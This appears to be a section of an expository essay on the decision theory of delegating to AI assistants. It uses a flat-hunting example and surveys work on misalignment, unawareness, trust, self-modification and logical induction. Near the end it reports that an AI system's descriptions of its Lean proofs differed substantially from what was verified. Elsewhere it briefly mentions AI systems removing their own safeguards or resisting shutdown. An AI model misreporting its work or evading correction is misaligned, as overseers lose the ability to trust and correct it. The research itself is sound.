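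| Work | What it combines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Utilities, false beliefs and biases | Deference and new possibilities |
| Lang and Forré | Utilities and an evaluator's beliefs | Deference and new possibilities |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Utilities, errors, incomparable options and deference | Differing beliefs and new possibilities |
| Garber and colleagues | Differing information and deference | New possibilities |
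| Ma and colleagues | Uncertain goals and a growing list of them | An explicit model of errors and false beliefs |
| Auster and Pavoni | Unawareness and delegation | Inferring values from behaviour that contains errors |

None of these works infers a person's error pattern while the list of things she might value is growing, or determines when an assistant with no interests of its own should defer to someone who hasn't thought of what matters most. The combinations that exist also simplify a good deal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), for instance, assumes that the person and the assistant both know the prior. Its conclusion calls this unlikely in real applications and leaves repeated exchanges between the two for future work.

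### Reserving probability for what nobody has thought of

A calculation with illustrative figures shows why the missing combination matters. As before, flat A is worth 2 to Maya if it suits her and −2 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant is 90 per cent sure that the flat suits her, and she gives the wrong answer 15 per cent of the time. Under the error-rate rule for deference, the assistant should sign the lease without asking her, because signing is worth 1.6 and asking is worth 1.5.

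Now suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.1 to there being a reason against flat A that it hasn't thought of. The probability that the flat suits Maya then falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| | Sign the lease | Ask Maya |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Reserve of 0.1, and she notices the reason as reliably as any other | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| Reserve of 0.1, and she always misses the reason and approves | 1.24 | 1.15 |

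If Maya would notice the reason, the reserve gives the assistant grounds to ask her. If she would miss it, asking is worth 0.81 × 0.85 × 2 − 0.09 × 0.15 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.15, and the assistant should sign. So an assistant that admits its list may be incomplete doesn't always become more deferential. In this example, asking is better than signing only if Maya would refuse the flat at least 45 per cent of the time when the unforeseen reason exists.

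The result also depends on the size of the reserve. When she notices unforeseen reasons as reliably as others, any reserve above about 0.056 makes asking better than signing. But the reserve covers only reasons against the flat, and there could be unforeseen reasons in its favour. If half of the 0.1 reserve went to those, signing would be worth 1.44 and asking 1.42.

These calculations assume that an unforeseen problem is about as bad as a familiar one. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) makes much the same assumption, which lets a decision-maker account for unforeseen events by raising the probabilities of foreseen events with similar consequences. This may explain why people suspect a catch when offered a lottery that looks too good to be true. But if the unforeseen problem would mean a loss of 20 for Maya instead of 2, signing is worth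 −0.56, and asking her is worth −0.65 if she would miss the problem. The assistant should then investigate further before doing either.

An inspection that reliably exposed the problem would raise the value of signing to 1.44. It would therefore be worth up to 0.20 if Maya would always miss the problem and up to 0.12 if she would notice it as reliably as any other. But it is hard to know what to inspect. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out that an agent who knew which possibilities she was missing could give each a small probability. An agent who knows only that she is missing something can't do this. The assistant could still estimate the size of the reserve from experience, for example by counting how often earlier tenants left for a reason that wasn't on its list. It has probably seen many more tenancies than Maya has.

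Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, offer a formal version of the reserve. They represent a catch-all hypothesis with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, they split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the probabilities of the existing hypotheses, as reverse Bayesianism does.

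Using a set of probabilities avoids false precision but can leave a decision open. If the assistant knows only that Maya would miss the unforeseen reason between 15 and 100 per cent of the time, asking is worth between 1.15 and 1.32. Signing is worth 1.24, so either could be better. Using a set also has a technical drawback. Bayesians can usually prove that their probabilities will merge with those of the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, and offers a "forward-looking" method that keeps a version of it.

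Maya can keep a reserve too. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a principal who learns from an agent about possibilities she had missed may then suspect that he hasn't told her everything. The principal can't ask another expert in this model, but Maya could ask a surveyor, or a second assistant that doesn't share the first one's list.

### When Maya should delegate

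People often hand decisions to others whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI system is aligned enough for this to make sense. They conclude that it depends on how closely the system's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", the range of options it can find or use.

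They begin with an assistant that shares Maya's values and differs only in its beliefs. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it exactly when she "totally trusts" it, as Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. The condition is

E_M[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

where E_M is Maya's expectation, E_A is the assistant's, X is any quantity, such as the payoff from a bet, and t is any threshold. If she learns that the assistant expects X to be at least t, she must expect at least t too.

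A principal can trust the assistant without adopting its exact probabilities. Suppose she thinks two states of the world are equally likely. If the first state is true, the assistant gives it a probability of 0.8, and if the second is true, the assistant gives that one 0.9. A bet on either state pays 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Her expected gain from betting on her own is zero, but delegating earns her 1 for certain because the assistant always gives the true state the higher probability. If she hears that the assistant gives the first state 0.8, she should become certain of that state, so she considers the assistant underconfident even though she trusts it totally.

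The condition becomes much harder to meet when values can differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if Maya is willing to delegate every decision, she must agree with the assistant's preferences once she learns its beliefs and values. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one option to another, the assistant must prefer that option too. And if the assistant thinks one event is more likely than another, she can't think the reverse. The theorem assumes that the assistant is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible options is rich enough.

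Suppose the assistant counts a commission as worth 0.01 units of Maya's utility. If one flat is 0.005 units worse for her than another but carries a commission, the assistant will wrongly choose it. Any bias, however small, leads to the wrong choice in some possible decision, so she can't rationally delegate every decision. But she loses less than 0.01 units from each wrong choice, and might gladly accept that in return for better information about damp.

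Delegating a particular kind of decision is therefore much easier to justify. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice can take what is inside or leave the box and get nothing. She always opens it, which earns her 2 on average. She could instead delegate the choice to Bob, who can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides. If he shared her values, delegating would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob adds 4 to every payoff half the time and subtracts 3 the other half, so he opens some boxes he should leave and leaves some he should open. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, delegating would earn Alice 1.92, so she does slightly better alone.

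The range of options an assistant can act on can change whether a person should delegate to it, even if it has no better information. In another example, Alice can use three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut, so a randomly chosen box earns her 0.67 on average. Bob reasons exactly as she does but can also use two boxes with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5, so a randomly chosen box earns him 1.9 on average. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he charges a fee of 1. Similarly, an assistant that knows of flats before landlords advertise them could be worth using despite a small bias. Being able to act on more options can also make things worse, since an assistant that can sign contracts in seconds may commit Maya to a bad one that she would never have come across.

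A principal can delegate partially by limiting what an assistant can do or what it knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study delegation to an AI system that may be misaligned and find that the best restrictions on its information are one-sided. In a medical case, the principal might let the system use informative signs that a treatment will succeed but restrict what it learns about harm. Presumably, this is because a misaligned system could use information about harm to find the patients whom the treatment would hurt.

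### Checking an assistant with imperfect judgement

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides are ideal Bayesians who maximise expected utility. They defend this as a benchmark and argue that if broad delegation is difficult between two ideal reasoners, it will be harder with opaque systems. But Maya has to estimate the assistant's accuracy with her own imperfect judgement, and this can mislead her in a predictable way.

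Suppose the assistant is right about 95 per cent of flats, and Maya checks its old recommendations with her usual 15 per cent error rate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5 per cent of the time. If she blames the assistant for every disagreement, she will think it errs 18.5 per cent of the time, which is more than her own 15 per cent. She will then keep the decision for herself, although the assistant makes a third as many mistakes as she does.

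If she knows that her own error rate is 0.15, she can correct for this and calculate the assistant's accuracy as (0.815 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.95. The correction works only if her mistakes and the assistant's are independent. An assistant that has learned from her approval may have picked up her mistakes. In that case, they will agree more often and she will overrate it.

Maya could also learn by trial and error whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version in which a principal repeatedly chooses between deciding and delegating, and sees how well each choice turns out. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better choice. They caution that this approach suits small or repeated decisions better than large ones. Maya could let the assistant book several weekend stays before she lets it sign a lease, though a good weekend is weak evidence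 that it would choose well for a flat she would live in for years.

### Trusting an assistant whose actions one cannot predict

The hardest case is an assistant that reasons so much better than Maya that she can't check its decisions one by one. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, defines trust in a more abstract way: one decision-maker trusts another if it has the chance to modify the other and doesn't prefer to. In this sense, Maya trusts her assistant if she could rewrite its instructions but doesn't want to.

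| Who trusts whom | What the trust would establish |
|---|---|
| An AI system trusts its later self | It has no motive to remove its own safeguards |
| Any agent trusts another | Its way of making decisions doesn't recommend switching to a different one |
| A person trusts an AI system | She has no cause to wish that it decided differently |
| An AI system trusts a person | It has no motive to manipulate her or stop her from changing it or shutting it down |

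Trust of this kind has to satisfy what the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call the Vingean Principle, which says that a theory of trust must allow someone to trust an agent whose actions they can't predict. Maya can't work out every move of a chess program in advance, or she wouldn't need the program. She can still expect it to win, because she knows something general about how it chooses moves.

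Demski and colleagues sketch three theorems about self-modification under updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent judges actions from the prior. They compare a self-modifying action with one that looks the same but leaves the agent unchanged, such as a robot pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The unmodified robot can then do whatever its modified version would have done.

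Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, which chooses in one step a policy for every situation the agent might meet. The theorem assumes a fair world, where a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. In such a world, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because it involves hardly any trust. The agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation, so it has no later decision-maker to rely on, and the Vingean Principle is not met.

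Theorem 2 is about UDT 1.0, which chooses each action separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will choose between a green and a red button twice, and won't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other choice is green, it does better to press red. Theorem 2 rules out such cases by assuming that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged alone. Given this and the same fairness assumption, the agent again has no strict preference for self-modification. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent's trust comes almost directly from an assumption that it makes good decisions.

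In Theorem 3, the agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will choose. Each self-modification can change only one response and can't force further modifications. Fairness now means that modifying a response is worth exactly as much as already having the modified response. The theorem also requires the agent to expect its separate choices to fit together and not to underestimate how much its best choice will achieve. Under these assumptions, the agent still doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself.

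Demski and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe, and the agent must reason about its own probabilities in ways that can lead to contradictions. The assumption about its best choice is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, which comes close to breaking the Vingean Principle. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, argues that an agent can do without this exact knowledge. If its estimate falls short by some amount, self-modification can look better by at most that amount, and the shortfall averages out to zero for a certain type of learning agent.

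Even with that improvement, the theorems don't directly apply to Maya's problem. They assume that the trustor and trustee share a utility function and a prior, but Maya and her assistant may share neither. Also, an agent with no strict preference for changing itself may be indifferent, and the theorems don't rule out that an indifferent agent changes itself.

### Computational uncertainty

The theorems also leave out the form of bounded rationality that matters most here. A person can have all the facts she needs but not have had time to work out what they imply. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty. Savage's bettor faces it, and so does Maya when she has read a forty-page lease but not compared its clauses.

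They start from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to claims it hasn't yet proved or disproved. A logical inductor that can't work out distant digits of π will learn to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent. Its estimates improve the longer it thinks. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research plans, such reasoners aren't perfectly rational but avoid a class of easily recognisable inconsistencies.

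Combining this with UDT is hard because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues hope that the agent can act as if it had updated whenever that helps. They illustrate this with a version of the coin bet in which the player can choose to pay $10 on heads, and receives $100 on tails if she would have paid on heads. Every degree of bias in the coin is equally likely, and she sees some practice tosses first.

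If the predictor considers only what she would do after the tosses she saw, she should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, her estimate is 11/12, so she should refuse. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should pay no matter which tosses she saw. An agent following UDT therefore uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does. An agent that treated its own thinking the same way could escape its bad early beliefs, but nobody has shown how to build one.

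One obstacle is that thinking produces no clear list of observations to plan for. Demski and colleagues would replace observations with the agent's complete state of belief, but a description of that state is larger than any claim the agent has yet assigned a probability. They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this size problem. They have conjectures, but no theorem, about what further conditions would be enough.

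### Two reasoners that improve with time

Demski now gives these questions about ideal decision-making a lower priority. In the project described by MATS, the two reasoners representing human and AI progress are both logical inductors. They update on what they learn in the ordinary way, which Demski considers closer to what happens at AI companies.

This fits a bounded person better than the earlier models do. Herrmann and colleagues have to assume that Maya is an ideal Bayesian, while a logical inductor may still be computing its beliefs. People are in the same position when they give an AI system feedback on moral questions they haven't settled, as in Demski's argument about the human prior.

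In *what comes with cheap math*, Demski reports on two months of this work with Anson Berns. They translate the total-trust condition, and the results that Herrmann and colleagues built on it, into the setting of logical induction. This gives them an abstract test of trustworthiness, which they apply to specific proposals for building a trustworthy system. Berns has concentrated on showing which proposals fail, and Demski on finding ones that pass.

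They did most of the mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote proofs for the proof checker Lean. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or the exact statements of the theorems, and had several times found large gaps between the AI system's descriptions of its proofs and what Lean had verified. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement is a good model of people and AI systems, which Demski regards as the bottleneck. This is similar to the situation the project studies, in which a person has to judge work by a faster reasoner.

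Demski notes that the model covers only whether a system has the right target, not whether training would make the system pursue it, and that the model ignores updateless choice and self-fulfilling prophecies. If the assistant predicts that Maya will like flat A, and she likes it only because the assistant recommended it, a test based on accuracy would still count the prediction in the assistant's favour.
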